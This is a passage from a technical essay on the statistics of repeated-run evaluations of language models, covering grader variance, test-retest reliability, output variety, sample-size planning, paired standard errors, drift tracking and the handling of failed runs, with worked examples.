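The grader term contains neither *n* nor *m*, so a strict grader makes the average too low however many outputs the tester collects. Strictness adds to the spread between runs only when different people mark different runs, and the system then looks less consistent than it is.

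The components also help with planning. Suppose a tester can collect ten marks for an item, and *O* and *R* are both 10, as in the essay example. Marking ten outputs once each gives the item's average a variance of 2. Marking five outputs twice gives 3, and marking one output ten times gives 11. Repeat marks are therefore a poor way to estimate average quality, though some are needed to measure the grader's consistency. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, uses variance components because an auditor can't tell from a single ICC whether to add runs, models or both. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the theory to essay marking, with separate analyses for human and AI raters.

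Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of short conversations, ten times each. The same five models then graded every answer from 1 to 10.

| Model that wrote the answers | Item | Output within item | Grader | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.530 | 0.266 | 0.947 | 1.486 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.882 | 0.238 | 0.503 | 1.130 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.634 | 0.076 | 0.339 | 0.564 |
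| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.393 | 0.000 | 0.427 | 0.830 |

Differences between outputs are the smallest component for every model. For GPT-5.2, the residual is about seven times as large. Not all of the residual would look like inconsistency between runs, because it includes both a grader's random noise and any steady preference the grader has for answers to a particular question. Isolating the noise requires the same grader to mark the same output again, as in the essay example.

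Three different models came first, depending on which model did the grading. Qwen gave its own answers an average of 8.02, which tied for its highest score, while Claude gave the same answers 5.99. In simulations with five marks per question, a single randomly chosen grader picked a different winner than the full panel did 51% of the time. Rotating the five graders across the outputs, with the same number of marks, cut this to 20%. The panel's average is only a reference point because it includes any bias that all five graders share.

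### Steady graders and accurate graders

A tester can check a grader's consistency by having it mark the same outputs several times. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, did this with its grader, GPT-4o mini, using 200 outputs per task and ten repeats. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

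*Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed study from medical education. Four models scored 122 short case summaries written by medical students. The scoring guide had two yes-or-no items, such as whether the facts were accurate, and four items scored 0, 1 or 2, such as how well the student had narrowed down the possible diagnoses. Each model scored every summary five times at temperature zero under each of four prompts. The researchers compared the scores with a consensus between two experts.

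The table shows results for the simplest prompt and the most detailed one, which added three scored examples with reasons and told the model to think step by step. The ICC is for the average of five runs, and the last column is the share of scores that exactly matched the experts' scores.

| Model | Prompt | ICC | Fleiss' kappa | Matches experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | plain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 59% |
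| | full | 0.99 | 0.99 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | plain | 0.92 | 0.59 | 58% |
| | full | 0.99 | 0.92 | 67% |
| Mistral Large | plain | 0.92 | 0.66 | 76% |
| | full | 0.97 | 0.80 | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | plain | 0.88 | 0.32 | 48% |
| | full | 0.92 | 0.52 | 60% |

Across all 16 combinations of model and prompt, the ICC was at least 0.88, while kappa ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. The same Mistral 7B scores had an ICC of 0.88, which sounds excellent, and a kappa of 0.32, which sounds poor.

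For example, suppose a grader gives weak summaries a 0 in 60% of runs and a 1 in the rest, and gives strong summaries a 2 in 60% of runs and a 1 in the rest. If half of the summaries are weak, the between-item variance is 0.36 and the within-item variance is 0.24. The ICC is 0.60 for a single run and 0.88 for the average of five runs. But two runs give the same summary the same score only 52% of the time, compared with 34% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.27.

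Averaging therefore accounts for much of the gap. The rest comes about because the ICC treats a score of 1 instead of 2 as a small error, while kappa counts it as a complete mismatch. Mistral 7B's averaged ICC of 0.88 corresponds to about 0.59 for a single run, which is the relevant figure for a student who gets one score.

Both coefficients compare a model's runs only with each other and don't use the experts' scores. Stadler and colleagues' alternative explanation, that the models may use the scale differently from the experts, therefore can't be the cause.

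The last column shows that a consistent grader may not be an accurate one. With the plain prompt, Claude gave the same scores in every run, but about 41% of them differed from the experts' scores. Mistral Large was much less consistent with that prompt but matched the experts on 76% of scores. The fuller prompt increased each model's agreement with the experts, including Claude's, even though Claude's scores were already fully consistent.

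### Scores for a caller's state of mind

Some companies want software to adapt to a customer's mood during a call, which would mean relying on a single score. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, tested whether such scores stay the same across repeated runs. Three models that accept audio, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini Flash, each processed the same segments of call-centre recordings four times. The models produced 213 measures, ranging from simple counts to judgements of emotion and engagement.

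| Measures with an ICC of at least 0.9 | Single run | Average of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 88 | 159 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 126 | 156 |
| All three models | 31 | 89 |

The average of four runs reaches an ICC of 0.9 when a single run has an ICC of only about 0.69. The averaged figures suit a company that studies old calls and can repeat the analysis, but not one that reacts during the call.

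Of the 31 measures that were steady on single runs in all three models, only 9 had nearly the same values in every pair of models. For each of the other 22, at least one pair differed noticeably, so at least one model was giving steady but wrong values. Agreement on the 9 doesn't prove that those values were right either, because the study had no independent record of how the callers felt.

Range restriction can also lower an ICC here, for example when most callers are calm and a measure of anger hardly varies between segments. The researchers removed measures on which at least 99% of segments fell into one category, but milder range restriction could remain.

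### Models that grade their own work

Many automated systems have a model check its own output. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a model produces something with a stated property, such as an example of a concept or a deliberately incomplete explanation. The same model then judges whether the output has that property. The researchers ran 12 tests of this kind on ten models.

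To check that the results were stable, they reran 200 cases five times each and calculated the share of runs that matched each case's most common result. The average share was 0.923. Each result was either agreement or disagreement, so the lowest possible share was 0.6, and coin tosses would have averaged about 0.69. The results were therefore much steadier than chance, though not quite as steady as 0.923 suggests. If the reruns included the first step, the figure also reflects changes in what the model produced, not only in how it judged that output.

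Average stability ranged from 0.825 for Mistral Large to 0.960 for Claude Opus 4.5, but each average comes from only about 15 cases. Cases in which the model usually approved its own output were slightly more stable (0.933) than those in which it usually rejected it (0.876).

The main finding is that models whose answers agreed more often between the two roles also reproduced more of a set of clinician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for the models' scores on a medical exam. This finding doesn't cover agreement between runs. Within a single model, however, the concepts it handled most consistently were no more prone to mistakes than the others. The link between models also weakened substantially when the researchers left out one of the 12 tests, the one with incomplete explanations.

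With so few models, this is weak evidence that consistency is correlated with mistakes in general. It's better evidence for the narrower claim that a model's approval of its own work is a poor indicator of whether the work is right. A model that leaves safety warnings out of its advice may also fail to look for them when it checks that advice.

### Human graders

Human graders are also inconsistent, so using them as the standard doesn't remove the problem. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) reviews over a century of evidence on human marking. In 1912 and 1913, Starch and Elliott found that teachers marking identical exam papers gave marks dozens of points apart. In a recent study by Messer and colleagues, 28 graders marked introductory programming work using the same scoring guide, yet the reliability between them was close to zero. They were also inconsistent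 when they marked the same work again. In a British clinical exam for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

These examples don't give a general error rate for people, because Challen and Zilles chose them to argue that any grader needs checking. They do affect how to read a figure such as Mistral Large's 77% match with the experts. That figure is close to the best anyone could expect if two experts working separately would match each other on about 80% of the scores, but well short of it if they would match on 95%. A study that compares a model with experts should therefore report how often the experts agreed before they discussed their scores.

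### Varied content and steady quality

In Zhu and colleagues' results, differences between outputs contributed almost nothing to the variance in Gemini's and Claude's scores. The researchers take this as a sign that stronger models produce more deterministic outputs. But the scores measure quality, and ten quite different answers can all deserve a 9. Some graders also gave scores close to the top of the scale, which left little room for differences. Gemini, for example, gave its own answers an average of 9.88 out of 10.

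A model asked repeatedly for an invoice total should give the same correct answer each time, but a user who asks again for a slogan, a story or a list of ideas usually wants something new that is just as good. For these open-ended tasks, a tester has to measure the variety of the content separately from the spread in quality.

There are several ways to measure variety in a set of outputs:

- The simplest is the number of distinct outputs, after grouping those that express the same idea.
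- The effective number of ideas also considers how common each idea is. It is exp(*H*), where *H* is the entropy of the groups, calculated with natural logarithms. If ten metaphors for time include eight rivers, one thief and one weaver, there are three ideas, but the effective number is only 1.9.
- The average dissimilarity is 1 minus the average embedding similarity over all pairs. It needs no grouping, but it also rises when only the wording changes.

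None of these measures considers quality, so random words would score very well on all of them. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, therefore combine variety and quality in one score. They imagine a user who reads outputs one at a time and, after each, asks for another with probability *r*. An output counts for its quality, from 1 to 10, if it differs from everything the user has already seen, and for nothing if it repeats an earlier one. If *u*ᵢ is the value of output *i* under this rule, the score for *k* outputs is

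utility = (1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*ᵏ) × Σᵢ *r*ⁱ⁻¹ *u*ᵢ.

The fraction in front scales the score so that *k* different outputs of quality 10 would score 10. Zhang and colleagues set *r* to 0.8. Here is the score for four invented systems that each write five slogans:

| System | Quality of each slogan | Distinct slogans | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one good slogan | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 1 | 2.4 |
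| Writes five good slogans | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Writes five uneven slogans | 10, 3, 8, 2, 7 | 5 | 6.4 |
| Strings random words together | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.0 |

Three of these systems have constant quality scores, but only one of the three would be much use to an advertising agency. The first two have identical scores, so only a measure of content can distinguish them.

Like pass^k, utility combines two properties, so a single value may not show which one is lacking. Five different slogans with a quality of 2.4 would get the same score as one good slogan repeated five times. It is therefore best to also report the number of distinct outputs and their average quality.

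### How much variety models produce

Zhang and colleagues gave 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 1,100 prompts that have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle", and collected ten outputs for each prompt. They counted two outputs as different if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A small model trained on 1,000 labelled pairs applied this rule, and another model scored quality.

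| Model | Distinct outputs out of ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama in the test, was the most varied of all 20 models but had lower utility than GPT-4o, so much of its variety was probably of little use. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility. Larger models did better when only the first output was scored, as expected, but this advantage disappeared when the imagined user was more likely to ask for another output.

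Both automatic steps add error. The model's groupings matched people's judgments on 79% of test pairs according to the main text, or 71% according to an appendix. Such errors could change the counts noticeably, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 6.74 versus 1.76.

Eight of the researchers each answered 100 of the prompts, and they produced more variety than most of the leading models. But this compares eight people with repeated runs of one model. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person asked to name the best car eight times would probably give the same answer every time. Eight people are a sensible standard if the worry is that millions of users will get the same suggestion. The researchers note that users need consistent medical or legal advice.

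Rewording the prompt or telling the model to be original increased variety only a little. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one raised variety to about the human level. These outputs are no longer independent runs, since the model's input includes its earlier answers. The models can produce varied answers, but in independent runs they seldom do so unprompted.

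### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

A larger study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), measured similarity between models as well as within them. It had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a social media page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

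These similarities are much higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for random pairs of answers, but most random pairs answer different requests and so rarely share even a topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter comparison, using answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas.

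Some of the sameness remains. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 to label the comparisons in 2,150 answers shared by the original team. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, and many other ideas appeared rarely. In 750 new answers from 15 other models, rivers appeared in 80.5%. There were therefore not two main clusters, but a user who asks for a metaphor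 about time will still nearly always get a river. Metaphors about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so the example exaggerates the lack of variety.

Neither study measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might favour that comparison too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they did not use them.

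Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate the quality of each of 750 answers. The raters often disagreed, and scores from model graders followed the average human rating less closely among answers of similar quality. Range restriction explains part of that drop, but the drop still matters for scores such as utility, which may depend on a model to grade several fairly good answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested five rewordings of the metaphor request. The most effective one told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With this prompt, the embeddings spread in more directions, with the measure of this spread rising from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, but the labelling model could classify far fewer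 answers than before. Much of the increase in embedding spread may therefore have come from more varied wording. The researchers did not check whether the new metaphors were any good, so the prompt's effect on utility is unknown.

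## Designing and reporting a repeated-run study

Anyone planning a repeated-run study should decide before seeing any results what stays the same between runs, how many items and runs to include, when to run them and how to handle crashes. A tester who keeps adding runs until the figures look good will report inflated results, which is one reason Lin asks researchers to state their stopping rule. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, also want testers to set minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

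### What to fix and what to leave free

Every run should use the same prompt wording, model version, settings, tools, time limit and grader, but sampling should stay random. Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero tests the system under conditions few users will encounter, and can also change the quality of the outputs.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench. They combined each model with two agent programs and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. With one of the programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero. Lowering the temperature did not make the totals steadier, as the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 percentage point at both settings.

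A tester who also wants to know about rewording can run every wording several times and report the two kinds of variation separately.

### How items and runs reduce uncertainty

Suppose a tester draws *n* items at random from a large pool of similar tasks and runs each one *T* times. As in the derivation of the ICC, an item's average score then has a variance of *B* + *W*/*T*, where *B* is the between-item variance and *W* the within-item variance. Accuracy is the mean of *n* independent item averages, which divides the variance by *n*:

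Var(accuracy) = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nT*).

Adding runs reduces only the second term, while adding items reduces both. The square root of this variance is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Treating every run as if it were a new item, a mistake Lin calls pseudoreplication, makes the standard error far too small. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated data for 20 tasks, with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 20 runs per task, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but pooling all 400 runs gave 2.5. With more runs, the pooled standard error kept shrinking while the correct one levelled off, because there were still only 20 tasks.

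Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula in one part of their paper and the correct one in another. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, the pooled formula would give a margin of 1.4 points either way, but the interval they report has a margin of 8.7 points, which fits the correct formula.

The *B*/*n* term matters only for conclusions about new items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where only the variation between runs matters. System A has no variation between runs, so its 60% is exact for its five items, but it might score 20% or 100% on five others.

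### Dividing 400 runs

Suppose a tester can make 400 runs of a system with 60% accuracy, a *B* of 0.16 and a *W* of 0.08, which makes the ICC 0.67. The last column of the table gives the number of items, run once each, that would estimate accuracy equally well. This number equals *nT* / (1 + (*T* − 1) × ICC), which follows from the variance formula.

| Items | Runs per item | 95% margin for accuracy | Equivalent number of single-run items |
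|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | ±4.8 points | 400 |
| 200 | 2 | ±6.2 points | 240 |
| 100 | 4 | ±8.3 points | 133 |
| 40 | 10 | ±12.7 points | 57 |
| 10 | 40 | ±24.9 points | 15 |

For accuracy alone, 400 items with one run each is the best choice. But single runs don't measure consistency, since a score of 60% could come from a system like A or one like B. Running each item twice does measure it, with little loss of precision. With 200 items, the tester would find that two runs agree on about 84% of them, give or take 5 points. Reporting pass^k requires at least *k* runs of each item.

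Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 items with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten items with 40 runs each. They assume that *B* is typically about five times *W*, although in their main results it was never more than about 3.4 times *W*. Adding items is still better than adding runs at lower ratios, because a ratio of 2, as in the table, gives a reduction of 67%. Once a tester has used every available item, such as GAIA's 165 questions, extra runs are the only way to improve the estimate.

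### The success rate of one item

Sometimes the question is whether a system can handle one particular task, and then runs of other items are of little help. The Wilson interval works well for small numbers of runs. If *p̂* is the observed success rate and *z* is 1.96, its limits are

(*p̂* + *z*²/(2*T*) ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*T* + *z*²/(4*T*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*T*).

| Runs | 95% interval if 60% succeed | 95% interval if all succeed |
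|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% to 88% | 57% to 100% |
| 10 | 31% to 83% | 72% to 100% |
| 30 | 42% to 75% | 89% to 100% |

With a 60% success rate, even 30 runs are too few to establish that the system succeeds more often than it fails. Estimating the success rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 90 runs.

The simpler standard error, √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*T*), is zero when every run succeeds or every run fails. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a zero standard error doesn't mean the true rate is exactly 1 or 0. They also derive the exact variance of the pass^k estimate for an item. If an item's true success rate is 80%, its true pass^5 is only 0.33, and by their formula an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of 0.29.

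Mustahsan and colleagues found that ICC estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per item on structured tasks and after 32 or more on complex ones, but mostly because they used an uncorrected formula.

*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows that as few as five runs can reveal inconsistent results. One agent attempted each of 32 test cases five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, so it barely reflected the inconsistency in half of the cases.

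Extra runs on only the 16 unsteady cases can help an engineer find out why they fail, but those runs should not count towards the accuracy figure because they would make it too high. An item with a true success rate of 90% has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five of its first runs, in which case it would get no more runs and keep a score of 100%. An item with the same true rate that failed at least once would get extra runs, which would tend to raise its score towards 90%.

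### Comparing two systems

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply two established methods, clustered and paired standard errors, to tests of language models.

A cluster is a group of results that are not independent, such as the runs of one item. The tester first averages the runs of each item and then calculates

SE = *s* / √*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the item averages. There is no need to estimate *B* and *W* separately, because both already affect the spread of the averages. Items that share a source, such as ten questions about one document, form a larger cluster. In that case the tester adds up the deviations from the overall mean within each cluster, squares each sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by *n*.

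A paired standard error applies when two systems attempt the same items. The tester subtracts one system's average from the other's on each item and uses the standard deviation of these differences as *s*. Hard items usually lower both scores, so much of the difference in difficulty cancels out. The variance of the gap in accuracy is then

*B*_d/*n* + (*W*₁ + *W*₂)/(*nT*),

where *B*_d is the variance between items of the true difference, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two systems' within-item variances.

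Miller recommended both pairing and averaging over runs but, according to Wang, gave no data on how much averaging helps. Wang measured it, using results from more than 100,000 pairs of models. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, these are typical values for models with about 50% accuracy:

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest gap that counts as significant |
|---|---|---|
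| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging helps paired comparisons so much because the same items tend to be hard for similar models. *B*_d is then small, and most of the remaining noise comes from the runs. Wang found this pattern on most benchmarks at ordinary temperatures. On one code-reasoning test at a temperature of 0.2, however, the variation between items was larger than the variation between runs, so extra runs would have helped less. For a quick check of published single-run scores, Wang suggests approximating the standard error of the gap as √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*), where *m* is accuracy.

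A small standard error for a difference in scores may apply only to the items tested. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on 104 banking-support tasks. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, and they report a standard error of 1.2 points for this 14.5-point gain. With 20 runs per task, run-to-run variation alone would produce a standard error of about that size. The result is therefore good evidence of improvement on these 104 tasks, but the standard error probably understates the uncertainty about other banking tasks.

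### How many runs a small improvement needs

In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Someone who ran an old and a new agent once each could easily mistake such a gap for progress. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

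2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

runs of the whole test, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The median σ in the experiment was 1.5 points. Detecting a 5-point improvement then takes two runs per agent, a 2-point improvement takes nine, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers cover only luck on a fixed set of tasks. Thirty-six runs could establish a 1-point lead on these 500 bugs without establishing that the lead extends to other bugs.

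The tester also needs a good estimate of σ. Wang shows that √(*W*/*n*), calculated from the individual items, is far more precise than the standard deviation of the run totals. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, the estimate from run totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from items. System B is an extreme case because it got three items right in every run, so the standard deviation of its totals is zero, while the estimate from its items is 24 points.

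### Drift over days and weeks

Repeated runs in a single afternoon measure random variation in the model's output. Spreading them over weeks also captures changes the provider makes to the model. Long-term users will experience both.

In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) built a test cheap enough to repeat daily, with a complete run costing under $50. It has just over 100 short tasks, such as naming a bird in a photo, decoding a cipher or listing the stops between two stations. From 17 to 31 August 2026, they sent identical prompts to 16 models at the same time of day, though they ran the most expensive models less often. Every model's score fluctuated, but no model got steadily better or worse. The rankings also changed, with GPT-5.6 Sol beating GPT-5.5 on 17 August but losing to it on 23 and 26 August.

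The rankings could change even if the models did not. GardenBench runs each prompt only once a day, so its within-item variance is unknown. If *W* is 0.08, as in the 400-run example, chance alone gives the gap between two models a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, so GPT-5.5 would score higher on roughly 40% of days. The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, but they took only the text tasks, about a third of the total. With fewer items, chance would move their scores about 1.7 times as much, other things being equal.

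An earlier trial in July looked more like drift. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on 26 July, and its score fell the next day. On 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the change may explain the fall, but chance alone would usually produce a drop after a record high. They cite a clearer case from 2023, when Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months.

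To separate drift from luck, a tester needs several runs in every round. If nothing has changed, the accuracies of two rounds on the same items should differ by less than

1.96 × √(2*W*/(*nT*))

about 95% of the time. *B* doesn't appear because the items are the same. With 100 items and a *W* of 0.08, the limit is 7.8 points for one run per round and 3.5 points for five. A fall from 62% to 57% would therefore be evidence of drift with five runs per round, but not with one.

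This test misses an update that improves some items and worsens others equally. A better check compares agreement within rounds with agreement across rounds. If one item goes from always right to always wrong and another does the opposite, accuracy stays the same, but on those items runs from the same round always agree and runs from different rounds never do. To check whether a smaller gap between the two agreement rates could be due to chance, the tester can randomly shuffle each item's runs between the rounds, recalculate the gap, and repeat this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled gaps are at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

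Even a real change in score may come from the test rather than the model. GardenBench requires an exact match, so a model that starts adding explanations to its answers would appear to have lost ability. Testers can guard against this by running an unchanged open model on their own computer in every round. If its score moves too, the test setup is the likely cause. Testers who track many models should also expect false alarms. Tracking 16 models over 15 days allows up to 224 comparisons between consecutive days, and about 11 of them would look significant by chance.

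Consistency can also appear to change between sets of runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks. Its result varied among pass, partial credit and fail on 25.3% of them. In a separate set of five runs on 50 of those tasks, it varied on 46.0%. Sediqin and colleagues treat the gap as a sign that five runs are a small sample. But chance alone would seldom produce a gap this wide, so the model, the setup or the choice of tasks may also have differed.

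### Crashes and time-outs

Some researchers count failed runs as wrong answers, while others exclude them. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped each query after 120 seconds and marked time-outs and unrecoverable errors as wrong, because users would face them too. Sediqin and colleagues excluded runs that failed because of the infrastructure, which they recognised by signs such as exhausted credit, a test environment that was not working or an agent that had used no tools. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues allowed five minutes, but Kimi K2.6 still ran out of time on 8% of tasks.

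Whether to score a failed run or replace it depends on what caused the failure. A failure that a user would also have experienced belongs in the score, while a run that failed because of the tester's own equipment should be replaced. The cause is sometimes unclear. For example, an agent that uses no tools may have lost its connection, or it may have given up immediately.

How a study treats failed runs can change its results considerably. If 300 of 500 runs are right, 150 are wrong and 50 crash, accuracy is 60% with the crashes counted as wrong and 67% with them excluded. Exclusion tends to inflate accuracy if long, difficult items crash more often. It also affects consistency, because an item with four successes and a crash is inconsistent if the crash counts as wrong but perfectly consistent if it is excluded. A report should give the number of failed runs and their causes, and show the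 results both ways if there are more than a few failures.

### A report on Systems A and B

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the study. Lin's list includes the provider, model version, query dates, settings, exact prompts, raw outputs, code and any departures from the plan. Mustahsan and colleagues propose an "evaluation card" that adds the benchmark version, number of runs, scoring rules and known limitations.

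Hsu and colleagues advise against merging the results into one score. Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of the two Qwen models supports this. Across five business areas, the extra training raised accuracy by 3.9 to 14.5 points, but the share of tasks the model solved at least once in 20 runs hardly changed. The model had mostly become more dependable on tasks it could already do.

Here is a report on the 25 runs each of Systems A and B, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets:

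| Measure | System A | System B | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% (23% to 88%) | 60% (41% to 77%) | whether single outputs are good enough to use |
| pass^5 | 60% (23% to 88%) | 0% (0% to 43%) | whether a recurring job can run without review |
| Agreement between two runs | 100% | 40% | whether running an item again gives any new information |
| Items with the same wrong answer every time | 40% (12% to 77%) | 0% (0% to 43%) | how much to check against an outside source |
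| Crashes and time-outs | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | whether the job needs automatic restarts |

The two accuracy intervals differ because A's repeated runs add no information about new items, so its 25 runs count as only five independent results. B's items show no sign of differing in difficulty, so its 25 runs count as 25 independent results. Agreement has no interval because it is the same for every item within each system, so the usual standard error would be zero, which would suggest far more certainty than five items can provide.

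A paired comparison of accuracy gives a gap of zero with a margin of 68 points either way, so these data can't show which system is more accurate. The difference in pass^5 is also weak evidence. Three items favour A and none favour B, but if each were equally likely to favour either system, all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time. The evidence on consistency is stronger because A was steadier on all five items, and under the same assumption all five would favour the same system only about 6% of the time.

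A team that wants a margin of error of 5 points on accuracy would need about 370 items for a system like A, however many times it runs each one. For a system like B, it would need about 370 runs in total, such as 74 items run five times each.
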